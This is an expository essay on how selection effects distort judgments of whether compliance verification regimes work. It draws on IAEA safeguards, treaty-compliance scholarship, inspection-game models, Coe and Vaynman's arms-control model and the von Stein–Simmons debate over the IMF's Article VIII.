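# Selection effects in judging whether compliance verification regimes work

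## What a record of compliance can and cannot show

A verification regime is the set of rules and procedures one party uses to check whether another keeps an obligation. Nuclear inspectors measure uranium stocks, auditors examine company accounts, and environmental treaties require governments to report their emissions. These regimes cost money and intrude on the parties they cover, so anyone proposing a new one, whether for arms, pollution or artificial intelligence, has to argue that checking changes behaviour. The easiest evidence to find is usually the record of an existing regime, which often shows high compliance.

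A state without the strongest finding under nuclear safeguards has not necessarily cheated, because its evaluation may be unfinished. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied its checks on civil nuclear programmes in 190 states during 2024. Of these, 137 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more locations. The agency reached its strongest finding, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, for 75 of the 137. In a 2026 statement to the agency's board, the EU put the number of states with this finding at 75 again and said the evaluation of 63 others was still under way.

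Inspection may work, but we cannot conclude that it does just because the states that let inspectors in keep the rule. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges many states to do what they already do, which is go without nuclear weapons. A government that does not want a bomb passes every inspection, and it would not have built one without inspectors either. The United Arab Emirates may be such a government. Rasheed, in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reported that the country had secured the IAEA's highest assurance for a fourth year and that it also runs a programme to support the agency's safeguards work. A state that helps strengthen the inspectorate is probably not kept from building a bomb by inspection alone.

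The same difficulty affects international law as a whole. The legal scholar Louis Henkin claimed that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Meyer (2014) reports in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* that some readers consider it "a calamity of causal inference" to conclude from such compliance that law drives behaviour.

### Compliance, effect and selection

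Compliance is behaviour that matches the obligation, and observed compliance is the part of it that the checks can detect. The effect of verification is the difference between a party's behaviour under verification and the counterfactual, which is what the same party would have done without it. The counterfactual cannot be observed, because a state either has inspectors in a given year or does not. More data will not solve this problem. As Scott Cunningham's textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* explains, the counterfactual never existed, so an analyst has to estimate it from other parties or other times.

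von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, puts the test for treaties in these terms. If a treaty really holds its members to something, then a member would have complied less had it not signed, or a non-member would have complied more had it signed, or both. Legal scholars call this kind of change "effectiveness" and keep it apart from compliance. Much of the literature concerns the effect of a whole treaty, however, and the effect of verification is narrower. A government may keep a promise because it made the promise, with the inspectors adding nothing. To isolate the inspectors' contribution one has to compare the same obligation with and without the checks.

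A selection effect is a difference between verified and unverified parties that existed, or would have existed, without verification. Selection effects are common because regimes are endogenous, meaning that whether a party adopts one, or what the regime contains, depends on the behaviour its designers want to change. A regime screens when it separates parties willing to accept it from those that are not. It constrains when it changes what a party does after accepting it. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, links this distinction to when a burden falls. A heavy burden before entry, such as a hard fight in parliament over ratification, deters governments that do not intend to comply, and so screens. A burden that falls on a violator after the breach can alter a government's interest in complying, and so constrains. A regime may do both, and either one produces a good compliance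 record.

Some scholars have concluded from this that researchers should drop compliance as a variable and study behaviour directly. Putnam (2019) calls that an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. Her objection is reasonable, because researchers need compliance rates to work out an effect, even though those rates are not enough on their own.

### The identity, and an invented population of 100 parties

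Economists write the problem as an identity, an equation true by definition. The version here follows *The Experimental Ideal*, a draft textbook chapter by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke:

observed difference = effect on participants + difference that would exist anyway

In symbols, let Y₁ be a party's compliance under verification and Y₀ the same party's compliance without it, and let E stand for an average over a group. Then

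E[Y₁ | joined] − E[Y₀ | did not join] = (E[Y₁ | joined] − E[Y₀ | joined]) + (E[Y₀ | joined] − E[Y₀ | did not join])

We get the right-hand side by subtracting and adding E[Y₀ | joined], the rate at which the joiners would have complied without verification, on the left. The first bracket on the right is the effect of verification on participants, and the second is the selection effect.

In an invented population of 100 parties, 60 join a verification regime and 40 stay out. The table gives both rates for each group, including the two that no observer of a real case would have.

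| Group | Parties | Compliance under verification | Compliance without it | Effect of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joiners | 60 | 90% (observable) | 85% (counterfactual) | 5 points |
| Non-joiners | 40 | 65% (counterfactual) | 40% (observable) | 25 points |

An analyst who compares members with non-members sees compliance of 90% against 40%, a gap of 50 points. Verification accounts for only 5 of those points, because the members would have complied at 85% without it. The other 45 are selection. The analyst cannot work out this split from the observed rates. Those rates would be the same if the members' compliance without verification were 40%, which would make the whole gap an effect of verification, or 90%, which would make all of it selection.

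Whether verification works in this population depends on which parties are meant. It raises compliance by 5 points among the parties that volunteer and would raise it by 25 points among those that stay away, for an average effect of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 13 points. With no regime, 67 of the 100 parties comply (51 future joiners and 16 others). The voluntary regime raises that to 70, and a regime that covered everyone would raise it to 80. A critic who correctly measured the 5-point effect and concluded that verification is nearly useless would therefore be wrong about the parties that matter most. Universal coverage would also fall well short of the 50-point gain an enthusiast might expect. Whether real non-joiners respond more strongly than joiners, as they do here, is an empirical question. They might respond less, for instance if they are the parties most determined to cheat.

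Even this arithmetic holds only if the regime has no effect on non-members. Simmons notes that states which never ratify a treaty may still adopt its norms. Suppose non-members would have complied at 35% without the regime but rose to 40% through imitation. A comparison of members with non-members would not count that five-point increase as an effect of the regime.

### Three points at which selection enters

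Selection can distort a compliance record through who joins, what the rule requires, and which violations come to light. Simmons finds the first two kinds of selection in almost every study of treaties and behaviour, because ratification is plainly not random and governments write treaty provisions with purposes already in mind.

**Who joins** accounts for the 45 points in the invented population. An analyst can try to remove this effect by comparing joiners with non-joiners that have similar wealth, forms of government or past behaviour. This works only to the extent that the relevant differences have been measured, and a government's real intentions rarely have been.

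Even if every party joins, so that nobody selects themselves in or out, a record of compliance can mislead if the parties wrote a rule they were going to keep anyway. An obligation's depth is how far it requires parties to depart from what they would have done without it, a usage that comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect, as Raustiala recounts.

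Negotiators can adjust a treaty's depth through details that look technical. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, measured cuts in emissions against 1990 levels. That baseline predated the collapse of the Soviet economy, so by the time Russia ratified, its emissions had already fallen enormously for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Meyer compares this with the American position in the acid rain talks. The United States argued for a standard based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed. A standard based on further cuts from the date of the talks could have been considerably harder to meet, because the United States had already made the cheapest reductions.

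An agreement can also have a large effect despite low compliance. If a country would emit 95 units without an agreement, it can comply with a cap of 100 without changing anything. If a cap of 60 leads it to emit 70, it violates the cap but cuts emissions by 25 units. Meyer argues that much of international law may combine low compliance with a large effect, particularly over longer periods, because some governments want the pressure of agreements they expect to breach at first. He supports this possibility more with mechanisms than with measurements. Still, it is enough to show that neither a good nor a poor compliance record proves whether an agreement worked.

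Shallow rules can also mislead careful research. If an experimenter could assign countries to inspection at random, the comparison would be free of any bias from who joins. But if every country already meant to keep the rule, the experiment would correctly find that inspection had no effect. That result would not show what inspection does when a rule is burdensome to follow.

**Which violations are seen.** Everything so far has treated compliance rates as known. In practice the rate in a report is the rate of violations that somebody found, subtracted from 100%. It depends on the detection probability, the chance that the checks find a violation if there is one. Leaving false alarms aside,

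recorded compliance = 1 − (share of parties violating × detection probability)

Suppose 20% of parties violate a rule and inspectors detect 25% of violations. The inspectors then find violations by 5% of parties, and recorded compliance is 95%. Suppose the regime then gets better inspectors, violations halve to 10% of parties, and the inspectors detect 80% of them. They find violations by 8% of parties, so recorded compliance falls to 92% even though true compliance has risen from 80% to 90%. Ranking regimes by recorded compliance would therefore favor the one with weaker inspectors. When violations halve, recorded compliance falls if the detection probability more than doubles.

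Recorded compliance can also rise when actual compliance has not improved. If violators learn to hide, so that detection drops from 25% to 10% while 20% still cheat, recorded compliance climbs to 98%. The whaling record may contain this error in addition to the problem of shallow quotas. Raustiala mentions evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data to appear compliant and may have exceeded its quotas by a wide margin.

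Unequal detection can also distort comparisons between members and non-members, because verification makes members' violations easier to find. In the population of 100, suppose inspectors detect 80% of violations among joiners, while outside observers detect 25% among non-joiners. Recorded compliance is then 92% for joiners and 85% for non-joiners. This gap of 7 points is far smaller than the true gap of 50, and it is close to the real effect of 5 points only by coincidence.

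What inspectors can see also depends on the terms a state has agreed to. Some states with little nuclear material operate under an older protocol that suspends their duty to give the IAEA an initial report on all of it. The IAEA noted in 2025 that this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible annual conclusion about them. In Iran, the obstacle is a loss of access. The IAEA's director general told its board in June 2026 that the agency had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium since June 2025 (IAEA, 2026). A year without inspection should not count as a year of compliance or of proven violation.

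### How selection can hide an effect

In the cases of joining and rule-writing above, selection makes verification look more effective than it is. It has the opposite effect when inspectors choose sites where they suspect violations. Suppose an inspectorate is responsible for 100 sites and visits the 20 it trusts least. Those 20 would comply at 50% without a visit and comply at 65% with one. The other 80 comply at 85% without a visit. In the raw comparison, inspected sites are 20 points behind the rest, which makes inspection look harmful. The identity splits this gap into an inspection effect of +15 points and a selection effect of −35 points.

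Health data contain the same pattern. *The Experimental Ideal* uses a 2005 American survey in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 respondents who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. The gap is more likely to exist because ill people go to hospital than because hospitals make people ill. Similarly, the people who choose to take a drug in von Stein's medical comparison are mostly sick.

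Inspection can have a large effect on compliance that doesn't show up in the record. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* describes an invented ward of ten patients and a doctor who knows how long each would live with and without a ventilator. She ventilates the five who benefit, and they gain 4.4 years on average, but they still live 0.4 years less than the other five because they were much sicker to begin with. The chapter also describes a sailor who turns her rudder to offset each gust of wind. The boat goes straight, so an onlooker finds no relation between the rudder and the course. Similarly, if an inspectorate matched its effort to the risk at each site as precisely as the sailor offsets the wind, all its sites would comply at the same rate, and a statistician would find no correlation between inspection and compliance.

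von Stein gives the general rule for the direction of the error. It concerns the unmeasured factors that remain after an analyst has controlled for everything on file. If the factors that lead a party into a regime are unrelated to those that lead it to violate, the standard estimate is sound. If factors that make entry likelier also make violation less likely, as a sincere interest in the treaty's aims would, the estimate overstates the effect. If they make violation more likely, as suspicion does when it decides who gets inspected, the estimate understates it. Arms inspections can involve both: states volunteer for the treaty, and the inspectorate then chooses which sites to visit. The errors then pull against each other, and nobody can tell from the compliance record which is the larger.

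## Models of why verification is adopted where it is likely to succeed

Governments decide which obligations to write and whether to admit inspectors, and inspectorates decide how often to visit, all with some idea of who would cheat. We can use formal models of these choices to work out what kind of compliance record each would produce. Much of this modeling grew out of a disagreement in the 1990s over whether treaties need enforcement.

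### The managerial view

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, argued that it is reasonable to assume governments are inclined to keep their treaties. When a government falls short, the treaty may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or economic conditions may have changed in ways the government could not control. Often the government has not calculated that cheating pays. The remedies that follow from this diagnosis are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Downs and colleagues call this the "managerial" school because its members treat non-compliance as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. Chayes and Chayes still saw a role for verification. They thought a high chance of discovery would deter a government planning a violation, even without sanctions, because discovery removes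 much of the benefit of cheating.

Chayes and Chayes did not claim to have measured this inclination to comply, and thought no empirical procedure could establish the overall level of compliance with treaties. They therefore regarded "states generally comply" and "states cheat whenever it suits them" as rival, untestable assumptions. They also knew that a treaty's effect may not match the level of compliance with it, and cited the whaling quotas as an example, but they considered compliance a fair first approximation to effectiveness because governments ordinarily write treaties to change behaviour. Others doubt that states comply as often as the managerial school supposes. Meyer (2013), in *IL/IR Symposium*, quotes von Stein's conclusion that it is not true that almost all states respect their obligations almost all the time.

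### Choosing treaties as orchestras choose pieces

Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was generally good but disputed what it showed about the need for enforcement. They give the example of a school board member who supported cuts to music education and wants to know whether the cuts did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a rival district that kept its funding. The orchestras make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments likewise rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break. A low count of violations could therefore mean that states will keep any treaty without enforcement, or that they only sign treaties that need very little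 of it.

Downs and colleagues support the second reading with a model of tariffs. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100% when they do not cooperate, and they consider a treaty that cuts both tariffs by the same percentage. Either country could gain for one period by raising its tariff while the other kept to the treaty. The other country would then retaliate by abandoning the treaty for some number of periods, T. The threat is enough to keep both countries in the treaty if

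one-period gain from cheating ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × benefit of the treaty per period

Here δ is the discount factor, the weight a government puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%. The bracketed term is then 1.85 for a two-period punishment and 19 for a permanent one.

As a tariff cut deepens, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the model's quadratic approximation, doubling the cut quadruples the gain from cheating. A 5% cut needs a punishment of only two periods, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19%. These figures come from payoffs chosen for illustration, so they are not estimates of what trade negotiators could achieve. But the finding that deeper agreements need more enforcement carries over to real treaties. If enforcement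 is scarce, governments will tend to sign shallow agreements and then keep them.

The two countries in this model see every breach. If each noticed only half of the other's breaches, the expected punishment for a single breach would halve, the factor of 19 would become 9.5, and the deepest sustainable cut would be smaller. Weak verification therefore pushes governments towards shallow treaties, just as weak punishment does, and the compliance record stays good in both cases.

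### The evidence from actual treaties

Downs and colleagues found little depth in arms agreements made before the Soviet Union began to collapse. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based intercontinental missile launchers at existing levels, but the United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II allowed each side's number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. They saw a similar pattern in environmental agreements. Most of the reduction in chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which restricted them.

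The START treaty is harder to fit into this account. It cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by about 40%, apparently with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that those cuts were measured against the behaviour of a Soviet political system that no longer existed. They may be right, but depth is then as hard to measure as any other effect, because it too requires a counterfactual. The same doubt applies to their reading of the Montreal Protocol. If manufacturers cut production early because they expected regulation, part of the treaty's effect came before ratification.

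Trade offers a better test of the model because the rules of a single regime became stricter over time. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the Uruguay Round, they also removed the veto and made authorisation to retaliate automatic. The model predicts this, but governments adopted both changes in one package, so we cannot tell whether the cuts would have failed without the stronger enforcement.

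Their most useful case for verification concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international rule limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges were three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which cost money and reduce cargo space. Compliance became almost perfect. Governments could now bar a tanker without the right certificate from doing business or detain it in port, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule was burdensome, so compliance did not rise because the rule asked little of operators. But the rule made violations both easier to see and more expensive, so we can't tell from this comparison how much easier detection contributed.

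Downs and colleagues offer all of these as prominent counterexamples to the managerial view, not as typical cases. They also admit that their argument depends on how often governments are tempted to exploit one another, which nobody can observe directly. If most treaties only coordinate states that want the same thing, as an agreement on technical standards might, good compliance without enforcement needs no special explanation.

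### When a state will accept inspectors

The orchestra argument explains why states might agree to rules that are easy to keep, but not why they so often fail to agree to any limit on arms when inspections could reveal cheating and an arms race costs both sides money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the failures to the inspections themselves. Monitoring must reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state.

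Their model has a monitoring state, A, and a state that may arm, B. The two bargain repeatedly over a prize worth 1 per period. In each period, A either makes an offer or takes a costly action, which may be an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. B can then invest in arms. An investment succeeds with some probability, and success is immediately visible. If the investment fails, A may or may not detect the attempt.

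Without a deal B invests, because new weapons would force A to make better offers. A then either puts up with this or resorts to conflict. Both outcomes waste resources, and a deal would save them. Coe and Vaynman call a deal "closed" if A relies only on its own means, such as satellites and spies, and "open" if B cooperates, for instance by admitting inspectors. Their Proposition 2 states that a closed deal is possible if and only if

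δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − Vᴮ) − k

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in an invented case |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight on next period's payoff | 0.9 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.2 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| W | B's value from conflict once it has new weapons | 8 |
| Vᴬ, Vᴮ | Value to A and to B if the deal collapses | 6.5 and 3 |
| S | Surplus created by the deal: 1/(1 − δ) − Vᴬ − Vᴮ | 10 − 6.5 − 3 = 0.5 |
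| τ | Chance that A detects a failed attempt | To be found |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from trying to arm minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the most B can lose by cheating. The deal is worth up to S more to B than its collapse, and B loses this extra value if the attempt succeeds and becomes visible, or if it fails and A detects it.

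In the invented case, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 3) − 0.2 = 0.25. The possible loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.5 = 0.045 + 0.405τ. The loss is at least as large as the temptation when τ ≥ 0.205 ÷ 0.405, or about 0.51, so a closed deal requires satellites and spies that catch at least 51% of failed attempts. If new weapons were worth 7 to B instead of 8, 28% would be enough. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear arsenals, arguing that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero because a few hidden weapons matter less when the other side already has many.

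The table's values for collapse have to fit the rest of the model. Coe and Vaynman prove in their online appendix that conflict follows the collapse of a deal if peace with B arming would leave the two sides too little to share. Here B's repeated attempts would use up about 1.05 in total and leave 8.95, while the two sides together expect 6.5 + 3 = 9.5 from conflict, so A fights.

Now suppose satellites and spies catch only 30% of attempts. A closed deal is impossible, and B would have to admit inspectors. An open deal must meet a version of the same transparency requirement, with the higher detection probability that inspectors provide and with values for collapse that reflect what they have learned. It must also meet a security requirement. Writing X for the value A would get from conflict with a state it has been inspecting, the requirement is

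1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)Vᴮ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X matters because inspectors who check for banned weapons may also learn how to attack a base or where a ruler sleeps. If they learn too much, A does better by using the information than by keeping the deal, and B does better by expelling the inspectors before A can act. With the numbers above, the condition becomes 3.95 + 0.9X ≤ 10, so X can be at most 6.72, only slightly above A's value from conflict without inspections, which was 6.5. If inspections raised X to 6.6 and lowered B's value from conflict to 2.9, a deal would be possible with a detection probability of about 53%. If adequate detection required inspections that raised X to 6.8, no deal would be possible.

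Coe and Vaynman find that some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspectors could check compliance without learning anything of military use. The trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing military secrets varies by activity and country. Plants that make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, are large and few. Turning the material into a weapon takes little space and could happen at many military bases, so checking for it exposes far more. A country with a free press and civilian-owned facilities also has less to lose from inspections than one whose army runs the relevant sites. Inspection by a third party that reports only whether the state is complying would help, provided both sides trust it.

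### What this implies for the regimes we observe

Existing arms control regimes arose where the trade-off was mild or where a state could check compliance without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the dealings with Iraq before 2003, the interwar naval treaties and Cold War negotiations.

Their model gives a different reason for caution than the orchestra example. Verification can change little under a shallow treaty, but in the model's worked case, B complies only because of it. If A could detect nothing, B would gain 0.25 by cheating and lose only 0.045, so it would arm. A study of that regime could correctly find that monitoring has a large effect. But it would be a mistake to expect the same effect in a country that refused inspectors, or for a weapon that nobody has managed to limit, because the inspections that would work in those cases may be ones the state cannot safely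 accept.

Comparing agreements with and without inspections would also mislead, because negotiators insist on inspectors only when satellites are not good enough. In the model, B complies perfectly with both kinds of deal, so an analyst would find no difference in compliance and might conclude that inspectors add nothing, even though removing them from a deal that includes them would end it.

The model assumes that A's information never contains false alarms and that, apart from the decision to arm, each side knows everything about the other's position. But real governments can misjudge why a state is refusing inspectors, so some deals fail even though both conditions hold.

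### The inspection game

In Coe and Vaynman's model, parties to a deal never cheat, but real inspectorates do find violations. A separate group of models covers the period after an obligation takes effect, when an inspector with limited resources must decide where to look. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) describe the aim as finding an inspection scheme that ideally induces legal behaviour from someone who may want to violate the obligation.

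In the basic game, the inspector decides whether to visit and the party decides whether to violate, and neither knows the other's choice. The party gains b from an undetected violation and incurs a penalty F for a detected one. A visit costs the inspector c, and an undetected violation causes a loss L, which is larger than c. A visit detects any violation and prevents the loss.

| | Party complies | Party violates |
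|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | Party 0, inspector −c | Party −F, inspector −c |
| **Inspector stays away** | Party 0, inspector 0 | Party b, inspector −L |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the party complies, but the visits are then wasted. If the inspector stops visiting, the party violates. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out the only equilibrium, in which both sides randomise, so some violation and some inspection always remain.

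Each side's rate has to leave the other indifferent between its two options. The party is indifferent when the expected gain from violating equals the expected penalty, which happens at an inspection rate of b/(b + F). The inspector is indifferent when the cost of a visit equals the expected loss it prevents, which happens at a violation rate of c/L. With b = 1, F = 4, c = 1 and L = 10, the inspector visits 20% of the time and the party violates 10% of the time.

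Doubling the penalty to 8 cuts the inspection rate to 1/9, or about 11%, and leaves the violation rate at 10%. The violation rate doesn't fall because the inspector responds to better behaviour by visiting less, until violating is as tempting as before. If the inspector kept visiting at the old rate, the higher penalty would deter violations. This result assumes that the inspector gains nothing from the penalty. If inspectors kept the fines, the violation rate would be c/(L + F), and doubling the penalty would reduce it from 7.1% to 5.6%.

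Inspectors at first find violations in 10% × 20% = 2% of cases, and after the penalty doubles they find them in 1.1%. Recorded compliance therefore rises from 98% to 98.9%, although true compliance stays at 90%. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, likewise warn that detection statistics alone may not show how good the monitoring is.

In this game, the party would always violate if there were no inspector, so the possibility of inspection reduces violations from 100% to 10%. But an analyst who compared two regimes with different penalties would find inspection rates of 20% in one and 11% in the other, with the same violation rate in both, and might conclude that inspections do nothing.

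In this model, better detection, unlike a higher penalty, reduces violations. If a visit catches only half of violations and prevents the loss only when it catches them, the inspector has to visit 40% of the time and the party violates 20% of the time. A method that caught every violation would halve both rates. Cheaper visits would also reduce violations, because visiting would be worthwhile even if the party violated less often.

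### Committing to an inspection rate in advance

The inspector in the example cannot promise to keep visiting parties that comply. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, review models of "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. Suppose the inspector commits to visiting 21% of the time. A party that violates now expects a payoff of 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05, so it complies. Violations fall from 10% to zero, and the inspector's expected cost falls from 1 to 0.21. Doubling the penalty would let the inspector achieve full compliance by visiting slightly more than 11% of the time.

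The commitment is hard to keep because every visit now costs money and inspectors find no violations. A legislature reviewing the budget would see a perfect record, identical to that of parties who never wanted to violate. If it cut the visits to 15%, a violation would be worth 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 to the party, and violations would return.

Limited inspections make the record even harder to interpret. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyses an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer series of periods, while the inspected party can see when each visit takes place. With one visit, two periods and a penalty for detection equal to the gain from a successful violation, the inspector should use the visit in the first period with probability one third. If the inspector can commit to this schedule, the party complies while the visit is unused and violates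 once it has been used. The inspector therefore always finds compliance, and violations occur only when no visits are left. A regime whose inspectors have a known annual quota could produce the same pattern.

Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study an inspector who wants a party to stay compliant and to report its own lapses. Random visits are better only if the inspector can commit to them. Otherwise, the inspector does best with visits on a predictable cycle, suspended while the party is paying fines for a lapse it has reported. *Commitment versus Flexibility* also considers the reverse order of moves, in which the offender acts first and the enforcer chooses its response after seeing the violation. An announced inspection rate then gives the enforcer less of an advantage, because the offender has already acted.

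### Screening and partial compliance

Some scholars argue that screening is itself valuable. Downs and colleagues suggest restricting membership of a regime to states that will seldom need to break its rules. The members lose whatever the excluded states would have contributed, but they can set deeper obligations and enforce them. This may be why many of the most demanding regimes are small. Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether governments have to choose between deep obligations and broad membership. In a reply to von Stein, the political scientists Simmons and Hopkins went further and defended the view that treaties constrain members as well as screen them.

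Screening is useful only if it sorts parties by the characteristic that matters. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state may refuse inspectors because it wants to arm or because it has other secrets to protect, and the refusal looks the same from outside. Iraq resisted inspections when it had no banned weapons to hide, partly to protect Saddam Hussein's security. A regime that treats every refusal as evidence of cheating will misjudge such states.

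Meyer gives several reasons why an agreement can have a large effect despite low compliance. One is that treaty language is often vague, so what looks like a breach can be one side's claim about what the rule means. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, a committee considers reports of non-compliance, and the parties then meet to decide on a response and in doing so define the obligation more precisely for everyone. A government in breach may therefore still be taking part in the regime and trying to shape it.

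Meyer also points to agreements that punish deliberate breaches but help governments that try and fall short. A government can reduce its punishment by trying harder, even if it still misses the target, but a yes-or-no count of compliance does not measure that effort. Governments also sometimes join a treaty to bind their successors. A later government that dislikes the obligation may comply badly and still behave better than it would have without the treaty. Meyer cites Simmons's finding that human rights treaties can improve practices where citizens mobilise and courts are independent.

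His argument is strongest where any improvement helps, as with emissions. Partial compliance is worth much less when one successful violation does most of the damage. In Coe and Vaynman's model, for example, B needs to succeed only once to shift the balance of power. A state that gives up most of a secret weapons programme but finishes one bomb has defeated the purpose of the ban.

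## Statistical comparisons of treaty members and non-members

Political scientists have tried to correct for which states join by comparing members with similar non-members. They have done this for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and for an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule on foreign payments. The IMF rule does not concern weapons, but the data on it are much better. Two sets of researchers reached opposite conclusions from those same data.

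### The IMF's rule on payments

A government that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises not to restrict its current account, so its residents can buy foreign currency to pay for imports and other ordinary transactions. Governments that run short of foreign currency are tempted to restrict these payments anyway. In 2000, Simmons argued that accepting Article VIII makes them less likely to do so, because markets lose confidence in a government that goes back on a public commitment. She estimated that governments that had accepted it were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than comparable governments that had not.

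von Stein went back to Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years, or 26%, and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%. But the Fund influences who signs. At its annual consultations it first encourages members that have not signed to lift their restrictions, and it usually urges them to sign only once they have done so. A low rate of restriction among signatories is partly a condition of entry.

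The timing of the reforms fits this account. Among states that eventually signed, the share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. After allowing for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish the behaviour of states in those four years from that of states that had already signed. Even more than four years before signing, future signatories restricted payments less than states that never signed.

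### A correction for hidden factors

Ordinary regression can allow for economic growth, currency reserves and other recorded differences. It cannot allow for a government's commitment to open markets, which nobody has recorded and which might lead a government both to sign and to leave payments alone. von Stein tried to estimate the influence of such hidden factors with a selection model, adapted from a method by the economist James Heckman. It has three equations:

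propensity to sign = θ + wγ + μ

signatory's propensity to restrict = α_S + x_Sβ_S + ε_S

non-signatory's propensity to restrict = α_N + x_Nβ_N + ε_N

Here w and x are measured characteristics, γ and β are their weights, θ and α are baselines, and μ and ε stand for everything unmeasured. A state signs, or restricts payments, when the relevant propensity is above zero. The model also estimates ρ, the correlation between μ and ε, separately for signatories and non-signatories.

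If a state signed even though its measured characteristics gave it only a 10% chance of doing so, something unmeasured must have pushed it strongly towards signing. If such states also restrict payments less than their characteristics predict, the same unmeasured factor probably affects both decisions, and ρ is negative. For signatories, von Stein estimated ρ at −0.53. The model assumes that the unmeasured factors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, they would lower the expected propensity to restrict by 0.94 for the signatory with a 10% chance of signing, by 0.43 for one with a 50% chance and by 0.10 for one with a 90% chance. An ordinary regression counts these reductions as effects of the treaty.

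For non-signatories, ρ was −0.34, which von Stein could not distinguish from zero. She suggests that the IMF is better at keeping unwilling governments out than at getting willing ones to sign.

To find the effect of signing, she calculated the average non-signatory's chance of restricting payments using both the non-signatories' equation and the signatories' equation. The two results differed by 13 percentage points in the first year after a state lifted its restrictions and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly by screening states, through the political effort needed to qualify for signature.

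### Early reform as part of the effect

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that evidence of screening does not count against constraint. They also argued that a government that plans to sign and cares about its reputation has good reason to lift restrictions before signing, to make sure it can manage without them. If so, some of the fall from 70% to 31% is an effect of the treaty, and Simmons's original estimate was too low.

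von Stein had considered this reading and rejected it. She noted that the Fund promotes reform first and signature afterwards, whereas it would presumably press for early signatures if the legal promise changed behaviour. She also pointed to the differences between future signatories and other states long before any of them could have been preparing to sign. Both points make selection likely, but neither rules out some anticipation as well.

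Her other two reasons are weaker. She argued that a government building a reputation would not relapse, and pointed out that states restricted payments more in the years after signing than in the year they signed. But the Fund seldom lets a state sign while it has restrictions in place, so restrictions will be unusually rare in the year of signature whatever the treaty does, and some increase afterwards is to be expected. She also cited her own model, which found that the treaty had little effect. The model counts reforms that states made before signing as the behaviour of non-signatories, which shrinks the gap between the groups. If the treaty caused those reforms, the model's estimate would leave out that effect.

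### Problems with the estimator

A selection model needs an instrument, a variable that affects a state's restrictions only by affecting whether it signs. Von Stein included several variables in the signing equation that she left out of the other two. Simmons and Hopkins objected that she gave no theoretical reason to think any of them met this condition. Without a valid instrument, the estimate of ρ depends on the untestable assumption that the hidden factors are jointly normal.

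The estimator also has a technical fault. States cannot withdraw from Article VIII, so they have no signing decision to make in the years after signature. Von Stein kept those years from influencing the signing equation by adding an indicator that equals one in every year after signature. This indicator predicts membership perfectly, so the model has no finite best-fitting coefficients. The estimator is therefore inconsistent, meaning that more data would not bring its estimates closer to the truth. Simmons and Hopkins found 1,232 observations for which the model's estimated probability of being a signatory exceeded 99.9999%.

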